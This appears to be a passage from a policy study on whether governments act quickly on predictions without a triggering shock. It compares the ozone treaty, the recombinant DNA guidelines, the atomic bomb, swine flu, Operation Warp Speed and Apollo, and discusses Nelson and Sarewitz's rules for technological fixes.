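A case in which an institution acted fast on a prediction, without a frightening event, would be stronger evidence against the need for a shock than the Cold War scares. The best candidates are the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, the 1976 American rules on genetic engineering, the 1941 decision to pursue an atomic bomb, and the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu. The United States also banned most spray cans that used ozone-destroying gases ten years before the ozone treaty took effect, and that ban needs a separate score.

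| Case | Warning | Rule in force or programme funded | Warning-to-action time | Event-to-action time | Passes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spray-can ban | June 1974 | October 1978 | 52 months | No event | None of the three marks |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | 1 January 1989 | 14½ years | 43 months from the ozone-hole paper | None of the three marks |
| Genetic engineering guidelines | July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 months | No event | 24 and 36 months |
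| Atomic bomb research | August 1939 | October 1941 | 26 months | 25 months from the outbreak of war | 36 months |
| Swine flu vaccination | February 1976 | 15 April 1976 | 2 months | 10 weeks | 12, 24 and 36 months |

Only the swine flu programme passes the twelve-month test, and it began with a soldier's death.

### Ozone: spray cans first, then a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, plastic foam and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine. They predicted that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer, though nobody had observed any such loss.

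American spray cans were the first target. Rowland called for a ban, the press took up the idea, and shoppers switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays (Grundmann 2018, *Ozone and climate governance*). In September 1976 a National Academy of Sciences report broadly supported the hypothesis, and a federal ban on non-essential CFC sprays took effect in October 1978. The ban covered products worth $3 billion, according to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello 2019). No event prompted it and the industry had money to resist it, so this is a clear case of action on a forecast alone. But the action was slow, and it meets the 36-month limit only if the academy's report counts as the first credible warning. The burden was also fairly light because alternatives were already in the shops.

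Other uses of CFCs were harder to give up, and European producers depended on exports. On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and information exchange but set no limits on CFCs. An accompanying resolution authorised the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to start negotiations on a binding protocol, with the aim of finishing within two years. On 16 May, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s.

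Formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986, and governments adopted it in Montreal on 16 September 1987. It froze CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 per cent and a further 30 per cent, which would halve their use by the end of the century. Halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, faced only a freeze, beginning in the fourth year (treaty text in FCDO, 1990). The State Department told its embassies to urge governments to join before the end of 1988, and the protocol came into force on 1 January 1989.

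The Montreal Protocol therefore does not count as fast on either clock, whether the limit is 12, 24 or 36 months. It looks fast only if measured from the opening of formal negotiations to adoption, which took nine months. The case for treating it as a counterexample rests on how early governments acted relative to the evidence.

### What the evidence showed in September 1987

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told a Senate committee that the case for controls had rested on "unproven scientific theories" (Benedick, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). He said that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live. The models predicted no global loss from existing emissions for at least another twenty years. The few available readings showed a decrease in ultraviolet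 light at ground level.

Official forecasts had also become less alarming. According to a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 9 per cent in 1982, but only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. A government waiting for the forecast to settle would have had less reason to act just before the Vienna conference.

The Antarctic hole did not settle the matter either, because no model had predicted it and scientists disagreed about its cause. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, overstates the 1985 paper by saying that it found CFCs to blame. Farman's team suggested the link but could not establish it. The evidence became much stronger in July 1987, when an American team wrote that there was little doubt about chlorine's role. An Antarctic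 expedition confirmed this soon after the signing, and in March 1988 an international panel reported losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. Benedick considers the cause proven "beyond dispute" from then on, while Grundmann says the panel agreed about the decline but not about its causes.

So governments had accepted costly limits before anyone had shown that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer over populated regions. Benedick had an incentive to stress how bold this was, but the published estimates and the dates support his account.

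### Did the ozone hole drive the negotiators?

The Montreal Protocol is an example of action on a forecast alone only if alarm over the ozone hole did not drive it. The negotiators maintained that it did not. They agreed to leave Antarctica out of the formal talks because nobody could yet explain the hole, and a case for controls based on it would have failed if the cause had turned out to be natural. Militello also concludes that the 1985 paper that reported the hole had a negligible effect on the talks.

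Others think the hole mattered a great deal. The policy institute IISD says in *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* that it spurred governments on, and Grundmann argues that it focused policymakers' attention because it was so unexpected. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023) traces the influence of NASA's colour maps, which spread quickly from late 1985 and made a local decline look like a hole in the sky. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international ozone assessment, showed delegates pictures of the hole. One delegate compared the official silence about it to a judge striking a remark from the record after the jury has heard it.

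Two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, a New Zealand newspaper story, *Protocol expected to help save ozone* (Papers Past), reported that scientists' growing concern, particularly since that discovery, had hastened the Montreal Protocol.

The timing suggests that the hole had a smaller effect on speed. UNEP had its mandate two months before Farman's paper appeared, and the talks ended about six months after the two-year target. The hole therefore didn't make diplomats faster than they had planned to be, although they might have missed the target by years without it. The pictures alone can't explain the size of the cuts either. They had been public for more than a year when the chair of the talks, Winfried Lang, said in February 1987 that a reduction of 10 to 20 per cent was the most that was feasible over the next decade (quoted in Grundmann 2002, *Transnational Policy Networks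 and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*).

The American government's position was one of the things that changed between February and September. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies in the cabinet were questioning the science and opposing the second cut. An options paper from the Reagan Library (2024) included delaying all action until more scientific information was available. In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that the further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700. It estimated that the benefits of the first stage would be about 100 times its costs.

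President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supported. The National Security Archive credits the decision to the economic analysis and to Secretary of State George Shultz's interventions, and adds that the Iran-Contra hearings had weakened the conservatives in the administration. The council's figures were forecasts of skin cancer among Americans and did not depend on what was happening over Antarctica.

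American companies also had something to gain from a treaty. They had complained that the spray-can ban gave European producers an unfair advantage, and the State Department warned that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict American firms alone. Under American law, the agency could regulate a chemical without scientific certainty. In 1986 an industry alliance that had lobbied against regulation endorsed an international agreement. A treaty would share the cost between competitors, and companies could no longer count on keeping the status quo by refusing one. In terms of Alesina and Drazen's model, *D* had fallen and a statute had raised *c*.

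Firms had alternatives to CFCs for spray cans, but they still had to develop many of the other substitutes. The Option Space therefore oversimplifies when it argues that the ozone hole worked as a warning shot because solutions were waiting, including profitable substitutes from the chemical company DuPont. Grundmann (2002) reports that cost-effective substitutes reached the market after regulation forced producers to give up CFCs. Reagan's instructions to the delegation (National Security Archive, 1987) listed spurring industry to develop substitutes as one reason for the freeze.

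The ozone hole probably affected the strength of the Montreal Protocol and, to a minor degree, its speed. Montreal is therefore not a clean counterexample to the claim that fast action requires a shock, but it remains strong evidence that governments will accept a costly rule before they have proof.

### Recombinant DNA: an immediate pause, then two years of drafting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment that could have put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

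In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal Science. They asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses until someone had assessed the hazards. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee and consider guidelines.

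The pause began as soon as the letter appeared, and nobody has shown that any laboratory broke it. But it was voluntary and bound no one, so it isn't fast action in the sense used here. It was also easier to achieve than a government rule, because few laboratories had mastered the technique and several of the people who had mastered it signed the letter. The burden would fall mostly on them, and they expected the pause to be short.

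About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, now argued against controls, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Lawyers explained that researchers might be liable if an accident hurt someone, which seems to have made the participants take the decision more seriously. On the last day, they agreed that most work could resume with safeguards matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should still wait.

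The NIH committee first met the day after Asilomar, but it took sixteen months to turn the statement into federal guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976. Members had to sort hundreds of possible experiments by danger, with almost no data on the risks, and decide which kind of laboratory each required. The guidelines were binding on anyone who took NIH money but not on private companies. Congress debated bills to cover everyone but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, passed a binding ordinance in February 1977, after months of argument.

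The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, so they miss the first mark and meet the second. If Pollack's telephone call counts as the warning, they took five years. There had been no accident, near miss or illness, which makes this the clearest of the forecast-only cases. Its weakness as a test is that largely the same people gave the warning, bore the burden and advised on the rules. Regulation that would hurt an unwilling industry is a harder case, and here the companies stayed outside the rules.

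### The atomic bomb: the war was already there

In a letter dated 2 August 1939, which the physicist Leo Szilard helped to write, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He wrote that one of them, carried by ship, might destroy a whole port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, six weeks after Germany invaded Poland.

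Roosevelt set up an advisory committee within days, but it met and reported at an ordinary pace for a year and a half. Creating it did not amount to starting a programme, and its first grant, $6,000 for materials, cannot reasonably be counted as funding a weapon that eventually cost about $2 billion.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less of the rare isotope uranium-235 than people had assumed, perhaps as little as a kilogram. The government formed a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to check. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that about 25 pounds of material would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that an aircraft could carry the bomb, and that the first might be ready by the end of 1943.

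British scientists had sent drafts and minutes to Washington, where the committee's chairman locked them in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this on a visit in August. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, received the official report on 3 October. Six days later, two months before Pearl Harbor, he described its findings to the president, who approved a much larger research effort but reserved the decision on building a bomb. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction in June 1942, 34 months after Einstein's letter and 11 months after the MAUD report.

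Because of the war, the bomb can't be a forecast-only case. But the war by itself does not explain why Washington sped up in October 1941, since Europe had been at war throughout the slow period too. The war had become worse by then, since France had fallen and Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, but the decision came within days of the MAUD report, which gave a weight, an explosive yield and a date. Einstein had raised a possibility in his letter and asked only for closer contact with physicists and help with money. The MAUD report made the bomb look like an engineering job that somebody, perhaps Germany, could finish.

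### Swine flu: ten weeks from one death to a national programme

On 4 February 1976 Private David Lewis died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratory tests showed a virus related to one found in pigs and to the strain then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. Perhaps 230 soldiers at the base had caught it. People under about fifty were unlikely to have antibodies to it.

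David Sencer, head of what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the plan on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million. He signed the funding bill on 15 April, ten weeks after Lewis died. This was much faster than any of the other cases.

The second law took longer. Insurers would not cover the vaccine's manufacturers against lawsuits, and a bill to shift the liability to the government stalled. At the end of July, an unexplained illness killed about thirty people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Officials feared it was swine flu. Tests had ruled that out by 5 August, but Congress passed the liability bill anyway, and Ford signed it on 12 August. The outbreak, which scientists traced to a bacterium months later, was a small acute shock unrelated to swine flu, but it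 got the programme moving again.

Vaccination started on 1 October. Officials suspended it on 16 December, after doctors had begun to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. By then, more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine. Investigators later counted 532 cases of the syndrome among recently vaccinated people, some of which would have occurred anyway, and estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Around thirty of the vaccinated patients died. The virus had disappeared from Fort Dix within weeks and never spread outside the base.

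One death is not an acute shock, so the programme counts against any version of the strong form that requires mass casualties. But officials were still reacting to an event, as they were after Sputnik, and it alarmed them because of a shock in 1918 that older Americans could still remember. The programme is therefore not a case of action from a forecast alone.

### Which of them are clean

No hidden shock lay behind the spray-can ban or the genetic engineering guidelines. Neither came within twelve months, so none of these cases refutes the strong form of the claim under the strictest limit. The guidelines refute it if the limit is 24 months, though they bound only people who took federal research money. The spray-can ban refutes it if the limit is 36 months, counted from the academy's report.

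In both clean cases, an agency already had the authority or money to act, so no legislature had to create a new institution. The people affected could also manage without what they lost, since shoppers had pump sprays and biologists could continue most of their research. This suggests that a forecast can be enough when an agency already has the means to act and the burden it imposes is modest. Two cases are thin evidence, though, and there may be other clean ones that nobody remembers because the danger never materialised.

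### What a false alarm costs

After the swine flu programme collapsed, the incoming health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer and asked two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. They found that the experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent but had not given Ford a number. Officials had also treated making the vaccine and giving it as one decision. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, suggested that summer that the government stockpile doses and wait. Nobody had settled in advance what evidence would change the plan, so the programme continued despite months without a case outside Fort Dix.

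Acting on a warning can be the right decision even if the warning turns out to be false. If a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being right, acting on it will look foolish nine times out of ten, even when the harm avoided the one time it is right outweighs the losses from the nine false alarms. There is a 73 per cent chance that the first three such warnings will all be false.

A false alarm may do more harm later, through lost credibility. Suppose that acting costs 5 and prevents a harm of 100 if the danger is real. Acting on a warning with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average. Now suppose a second warning is coming with a 50 per cent chance of being right, so that acting on it would be worth 45. If a false alarm now cuts the chance that anyone will act on the second warning from certainty to 40 per cent, it destroys 60 per cent of that 45, or 27. The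 first warning has a 90 per cent chance of being false, so the expected loss is about 24, far more than the gain of 5. Acting would still be right if the loss of trust were small enough or if no stronger warning were coming. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a cheap, reversible first step, such as Sabin's stockpile, may be better than a full response to a weak warning.

The genetic engineering rules were also, in part, a false alarm. The feared organisms never appeared, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978. This caused little embarrassment because the guidelines had been written to be revised. The ozone negotiators also planned regular scientific reviews, and used them to tighten the treaty when the damage turned out to be worse than forecast. A successful response can look like a false alarm too. After the Year 2000 computer bug caused few problems,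 people disagreed about whether the repairs had been necessary. The swine flu alarm was clearly false, because the virus vanished months before anyone received the vaccine.

It is less clear whether 1976 made governments slower to act afterwards. When a new swine flu strain appeared in 2009, American officials ordered vaccine at once but left the decision to use it until later, as Neustadt and Fineberg would have advised. The pandemic came but was milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating it. In 2014 the WHO knew about an Ebola outbreak in West Africa by March but did not declare an emergency until August. Some observers blamed the earlier criticism for the delay. That is plausible but hard to prove, and the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 within a month of the first reports from China.

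## How does a measurable objective speed up work?

When American officials began vaccinating people against swine flu in 1976, they had not decided what evidence would make them stop. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, had a number of doses to produce, a date for the first doses and a standard each vaccine had to meet. The first Americans outside clinical trials were vaccinated on 14 December 2020, seven months after the programme began and less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genome.

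Comparing Warp Speed with other responses to COVID-19 can show what a clear objective adds. Mask rules and plans for the next pandemic had no agreed measure of success, and people disputed them more or carried them out more slowly. Warp Speed can't show whether a clear objective is enough without a shock, because the pandemic was itself a shock.

A measurable objective speeds up work mainly by letting funders check results instead of controlling how the money is spent. A finance ministry that can't tell whether a programme is succeeding has to control its spending, so managers must ask permission for each contract and change of plan. If the ministry can check results, it can hand over the money and let managers choose their methods. It can pay several rival teams at once, because a test will show which succeeded, and it can order the product before the test ends. It can also spot delays in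 time to act, and stop a failing project without a long argument about whether it has failed.

### Choosing vaccines to fit the deadline

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) gives the programme's goal as 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. This was ambitious, because vaccines usually take ten years or longer to develop, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. According to BioCentury, a trade publication, critics pointed out that nobody had taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years.

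Managers used the goal to decide which vaccines to back. A candidate needed promising data from animals or early human trials. It had to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020 and give results by the middle of 2021. The company also had to show that it could make more than 100 million doses by then. These requirements excluded any vaccine that would take until 2023, even a better one, so nobody had to argue about its scientific merit.

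General Gustave Perna, who ran the programme's operations, told senators that its mission, which he called "clear", was to "save lives by distributing safe and effective countermeasures" (Perna, 2021). Everyone could agree with that mission, but it gave no basis for choosing between companies.

Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, was the programme's scientific head. In an interview on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, he recalled that before taking the job he mainly wanted to know whether anyone would interfere, and that he asked, "Is this empowered 100%?" GAO reports that the government committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, about $8.8 billion of it through a flexible type of agreement that lets the two sides negotiate terms for each project. The emergency and the president's support probably gave Slaoui as much freedom as the objective did, but unlike the objective,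 they gave no way to judge whether he was using it well.

The FDA, not Warp Speed, decided whether a vaccine was good enough. In June 2020 it told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least 50 per cent of cases compared with a placebo. In October it asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. President Donald Trump complained that this would make it harder to approve a vaccine before the November election. The FDA had published its terms, so relaxing them to suit him would have been obvious. The first two vaccines were about 95 per cent effective.

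### Six candidates and a test

If each candidate vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of working, independent of the others, a government that backs six candidates instead of one raises its chance of getting a vaccine from 30 per cent to about 88 per cent, because the chance that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent.

Having six candidate vaccines instead of one is useful only if someone can find out which one works. Without a trial, the government would have to pick one of the six blindly, and its chance of picking a working vaccine would still be 30 per cent.

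Suppose a government has six candidate vaccines, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working, and a poor trial that passes 80 per cent of vaccines that work and 30 per cent of those that don't. On average, 24 per cent of candidates work and pass (0.3 × 0.8), while 21 per cent don't work but pass (0.7 × 0.3), so only 53 per cent of those that pass actually work. At least one of the six will almost always pass, and a government that picks at random from those that pass gets a working vaccine about 52 per cent of the time. A perfectly accurate trial would raise that to 88 per cent with the same six candidates.

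Each extra candidate raises the chance of success by less than the one before. Going from five to six raises it from 83 to 88 per cent. If a candidate costs $2 billion, roughly Warp Speed's spending divided by six, the sixth is worth backing only if a vaccine is worth more than about $40 billion. Congress had already provided more than $2 trillion in relief in March 2020, so a vaccine was worth far more than $40 billion.

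In practice, several vaccine candidates may fail together because they share a flaw. Warp Speed's managers tried to limit this risk by choosing different platforms, or methods of getting the body to recognise the virus. Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, a blog post, quotes the managers' plan for eight candidates, two on each of four platforms. By January 2021 the managers had announced six, two on each of three platforms.

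Spreading candidates across several platforms raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a platform has a 50 per cent chance of working, and a candidate on a working platform has a 60 per cent chance. Each candidate then has a 30 per cent chance of success, however the candidates are spread. Six candidates on a single platform have only about a 50 per cent chance of producing at least one success, because they all fail if the platform does. Two candidates on each of three platforms have about an 80 per cent chance.

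All six vaccines taught the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, they would probably all have failed. But GAO's online tracker showed that the FDA had authorised three vaccines by August 2021.

### Doing several steps at once

Companies usually develop a vaccine one step at a time, partly to limit their losses. A phase 1 trial usually tests safety in fewer than 100 people, while a phase 3 trial may involve thousands and costs much more. Each result helps the company decide whether to pay for the next step. Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn, in their own account, *Developing safe and effective COVID vaccines* (2020), describe supporting the necessary steps at the same time instead.

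| Step | Usual practice | Under Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | At least half the companies had not finished some of them when phase 1 began |
| Human trials | Mostly one phase after another | Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 began it before finishing phase 1 |
| Checking phase 2 data before phase 3 | About six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company |
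| Large-scale manufacturing | After most of the testing | During the trials |

Slaoui said his team had worked out which parts of the process it could accelerate and which it shouldn't (Simunaci, *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*). All six companies still collected safety and antibody data from small groups before starting large trials. But one company told GAO that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

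The government also bought doses before anyone knew whether they would work. According to GAO's later report, it signed production contracts for all six candidates between July and November 2020, before the first authorisation. Slaoui's interviewer noted that hundreds of millions of doses might have to be thrown away.

Suppose that preparing a factory takes six months and costs $1 billion, and that the vaccine has a 70 per cent chance of failing its trial. If the government prepares the factory before the trial result, it wastes $700 million on average, but it saves six months whenever the vaccine works. In January 2021 COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day, so six months was worth far more than $700 million.

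An early order is safer if the buyer can define what it is ordering. Pfizer took no government money for development, but in July 2020 the US government ordered 100 million doses from it for nearly $2 billion, to be paid only if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Without an accepted test, the company could not have known what it had to deliver, and the government would have found it hard to refuse a poor product.

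Pfizer's vaccine was the first that the FDA authorised, so it is hard to say how much of the speed came from Warp Speed. The company had strong commercial reasons to hurry, and researchers had been working on the underlying technology for decades. The programme's contribution is clearer in the financial risk it took on for other companies and the number of candidates it kept going.

### The target it missed

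By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses to the government, about a fifth of 300 million. GAO concluded that the programme had not yet met its production goal.

Even this famous target was less precise than it sounded. The official wording set a date for the first doses but not for the 300 million. By that wording, the programme met its deadline with more than two weeks to spare and was still working towards the total. Slaoui and Hepburn had written of 300 million doses in the first half of 2021, and the government had delivered that many by early May. But when Trump announced the programme, Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged too optimistic by a factor of about ten.

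The target still made the shortfall obvious. The two companies with authorised vaccines were contracted to supply 200 million doses by the end of March, and by the end of January they had supplied 32 per cent of them. GAO could then ask why. Too few plants could fill vials, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Officials had already used emergency powers to give 18 supply contracts priority, arranged visas for technicians and asked for 16 military staff to check quality at two sites. A national target makes it easier to judge how much each bottleneck matters, although officials might have found these bottlenecks without one, since factory managers notice missing supplies.

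The goal was set in doses produced rather than people vaccinated. By the end of January, doctors, nurses and pharmacists had given only about 30 million doses, less than half of the doses released. BioCentury lists the vaccination effort among the programme's failures, and the incoming Biden administration had to set a separate target for it.

Warp Speed counts as fast action even though it later missed a production target, because the programme was under way by mid-May 2020, less than four months after the WHO declared an emergency.

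### A man on the Moon by 1970

On 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin, a Soviet pilot, became the first person to orbit the Earth. Kennedy then asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a contest in space that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that the country had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first, because the Soviet Union would also need a much bigger rocket than it had.

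On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely within a decade, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Moon Race* (2012) summarises the goal. Congress raised NASA's budget that summer. The Apollo programme therefore passes the twelve-month test, though it too followed an alarming event.

Kennedy's goal had a deadline and an end state that anyone with a television could check. A robot on the surface, a flight around the Moon, or a landing with no way home would not have met it.

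NASA's engineers still had to choose a route, and the deadline helped settle the argument. One option was to fly a single large spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface and back, which required a bigger rocket than any the agency was building. Another was to launch the parts on two rockets and join them in Earth orbit. The third was to leave the return ship in orbit around the Moon and send down only a small lander. This needed just one launch, but the astronauts aboard the lander would die if it could not rejoin the ship.

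Von Braun's team had favoured joining the spacecraft's parts near Earth, which would also have given NASA useful experience for building space stations. In June 1962 he backed the plan that used a small lander because he thought it offered the best chance of success within the decade, and NASA announced the choice the following month. If Kennedy had asked for a strong long-term presence in space, the case for joining the parts near Earth would have been stronger.

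The deadline also led NASA to change how it tested rockets. In September 1963 two officials told George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, that a landing within the decade was unlikely at an acceptable risk. NASA had planned to test the Moon rocket one stage at a time, but Mueller ordered engineers to fly all the stages together from the first launch, which saved several flights. The first launch succeeded in November 1967. Because the date was fixed, Mueller learned about the delay six years before the deadline, early enough to change the plan.

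The hurry may also have contributed to the deaths of three astronauts in January 1967, when fire broke out in their spacecraft during a rehearsal on the ground. NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968. Many accounts blame schedule pressure for some of the poor workmanship that investigators found.

The goal outlasted some of the alarm that led to it. *The Moon Race* argues that the lack of a Soviet competitor became clear within a few years. The Soviet Union did have a secret landing programme, but it was far behind. American politicians could have cut Apollo then, but the commitment was public and had a deadline, and Kennedy's murder in 1963 had made it harder to abandon.

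A measurable objective makes it easy to know when to stop, even for people who would have liked to continue. After Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, nobody could argue that the job was unfinished, and support for further flights fell. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three landings it had planned.

### Nelson's question

Just before the launch of Apollo 11, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led as many as 150 people to the launch site in Florida. He told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that the government could better spend the money feeding people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, Paine replied that poverty made Apollo "look like child's play", and that he would cancel the launch if doing so would solve the problems Abernathy described.

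In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that can put a man on the Moon can't solve the problems of its ghettos, the poor and mostly Black districts of its cities. He thought that politicians caring more about the Moon was only part of the explanation.

Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, accepts that money explains some gaps in know-how. For example, drug companies neglect tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But other problems remain unsolved even though solving them would make someone rich. By 2002, doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but had not found a cure for breast or prostate cancer.

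Nelson's tentative explanation is that knowledge advances fastest where people can run a well-defined experiment and get "sharp and reliable feedback". Engineers can test a new wing in a wind tunnel, away from passengers and weather, and learn roughly how it will fly. Other engineers can then repeat the test and improve the design. A strong science helps, but Nelson argues that being able to experiment usefully with a technology also strengthens the science behind it.

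Sailors learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. They could use the discovery because it was easy to describe and hard to get wrong. But when a teaching method works in one school, the reason may be a gifted teacher, the other children in the class or what happens at home, so nobody can say precisely which parts another school should copy. The method's effects may take years to appear, and evaluators may disagree about which ones matter. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, still saw little progress in how societies educate children.

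In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science had developed to handle. They argued that a society with many different values has no public good that everyone accepts and no objective definition of fairness, so its members cannot agree on what a solution would be. Nelson thinks the main trouble with schools is that we can't tell what works, but on Rittel and Webber's account, people would still disagree about what to aim for even with perfect evidence of what works.

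Neither account explains everything about poverty. Among Americans aged 65 and over, the poverty rate fell from 35 per cent in 1959 to about 15 per cent in the mid-1970s, largely because Congress raised pensions. The government had an official poverty line, knew how to send cheques and was willing to pay. So part of what Abernathy asked for was measurable and achievable, and political choice seems a better explanation for why younger families did not get it. Improving the schools in the same districts would have been harder, even with the money.

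### When a technical programme can work

In December 2008, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, published three rules in *Nature* for recognising problems that a technology can fix. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

- The technology must itself contain most of what links the problem to the solution. A vaccine protects the child even in a badly run health system, but a reading method depends on the teacher.
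- People must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents, schools and insurers can then coordinate because they can all see the benefit.
- Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccines have had one for more than two centuries, but no method of teaching reading has become dominant for long.

COVID-19 vaccines fit the rules well, but masks don't, even though both were used against the same danger. In *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Sarewitz writes that a mask's benefit depends on its material, how people wear it, where they are and how close they stand to others. Researchers are almost as uncertain about how well masks work as they were a century ago, despite having better tools. People who disagreed about masks could therefore each find some evidence for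 their view. Sarewitz called the vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar" and warned against drawing general lessons from them.

A technology that meets the rules also requires less agreement about everything else. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, quotes Sarewitz and Nelson as saying that a successful fix lets people keep the "diversity of values and interests" that blocks other solutions. People can want a vaccine that works without changing their politics. In Alesina and Drazen's terms, the gap between winners and losers is small, so groups have less reason to hold out.

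That argument applies better to making vaccines than to getting everyone to take them. Sarewitz wrote that the technology "even trumps politics", but in 2021 Americans fought bitterly over vaccine mandates, and Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated. The trials had shown that the vaccines prevented disease, but they could not settle whether employers should be able to dismiss workers for refusing vaccination.

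The requirement of an existing technical core also has exceptions. According to GAO, four of Warp Speed's six candidates used platforms that had never produced a licensed vaccine, though scientists had studied them for years. Nobody had achieved a nuclear chain reaction when Roosevelt expanded the atomic bomb project in 1941. The rule is a reasonable guide to the odds of success, but a government may sensibly accept poor odds if the potential benefit is large and a test will show clearly whether the attempt has failed. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz similarly treat the three rules as a screen within a wider process of choosing technologies.

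When a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz advises governments not to promise quick results from research on it. Nelson thinks spending heavily on improving practice is usually wasteful while understanding is weak, because researchers have little to guide them and can't easily tell whether a new method is better. He would first fund the science, and perhaps change the practice so that people can experiment with it. He expects this to take a long time.

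## Can a clear target replace a shock?

Apollo and Operation Warp Speed both had measurable targets, but each followed a shock or an alarming event. Programmes that had a target but no recent disaster are a better guide to what a target can do alone.

| Programme | Target | Measure | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government's Year 2000 repairs | No disruption to critical federal systems on 1 January 2000 | Share of critical systems ready for the date | Under four years from the first congressional hearing | 99.9 per cent ready by December 1999 |
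| Smallpox eradication | No cases anywhere within ten years | Reported cases | Ten years and ten months | Last natural case in October 1977 |
| US smallpox vaccination of health workers | Up to 500,000 volunteers in the first stage | People vaccinated | Planned for weeks, ran through 2003 | Fewer than 40,000 |
| US "war on cancer" | Conquest of cancer | None agreed | Law within a year of the president's request | Death rate rose for two more decades, then fell |
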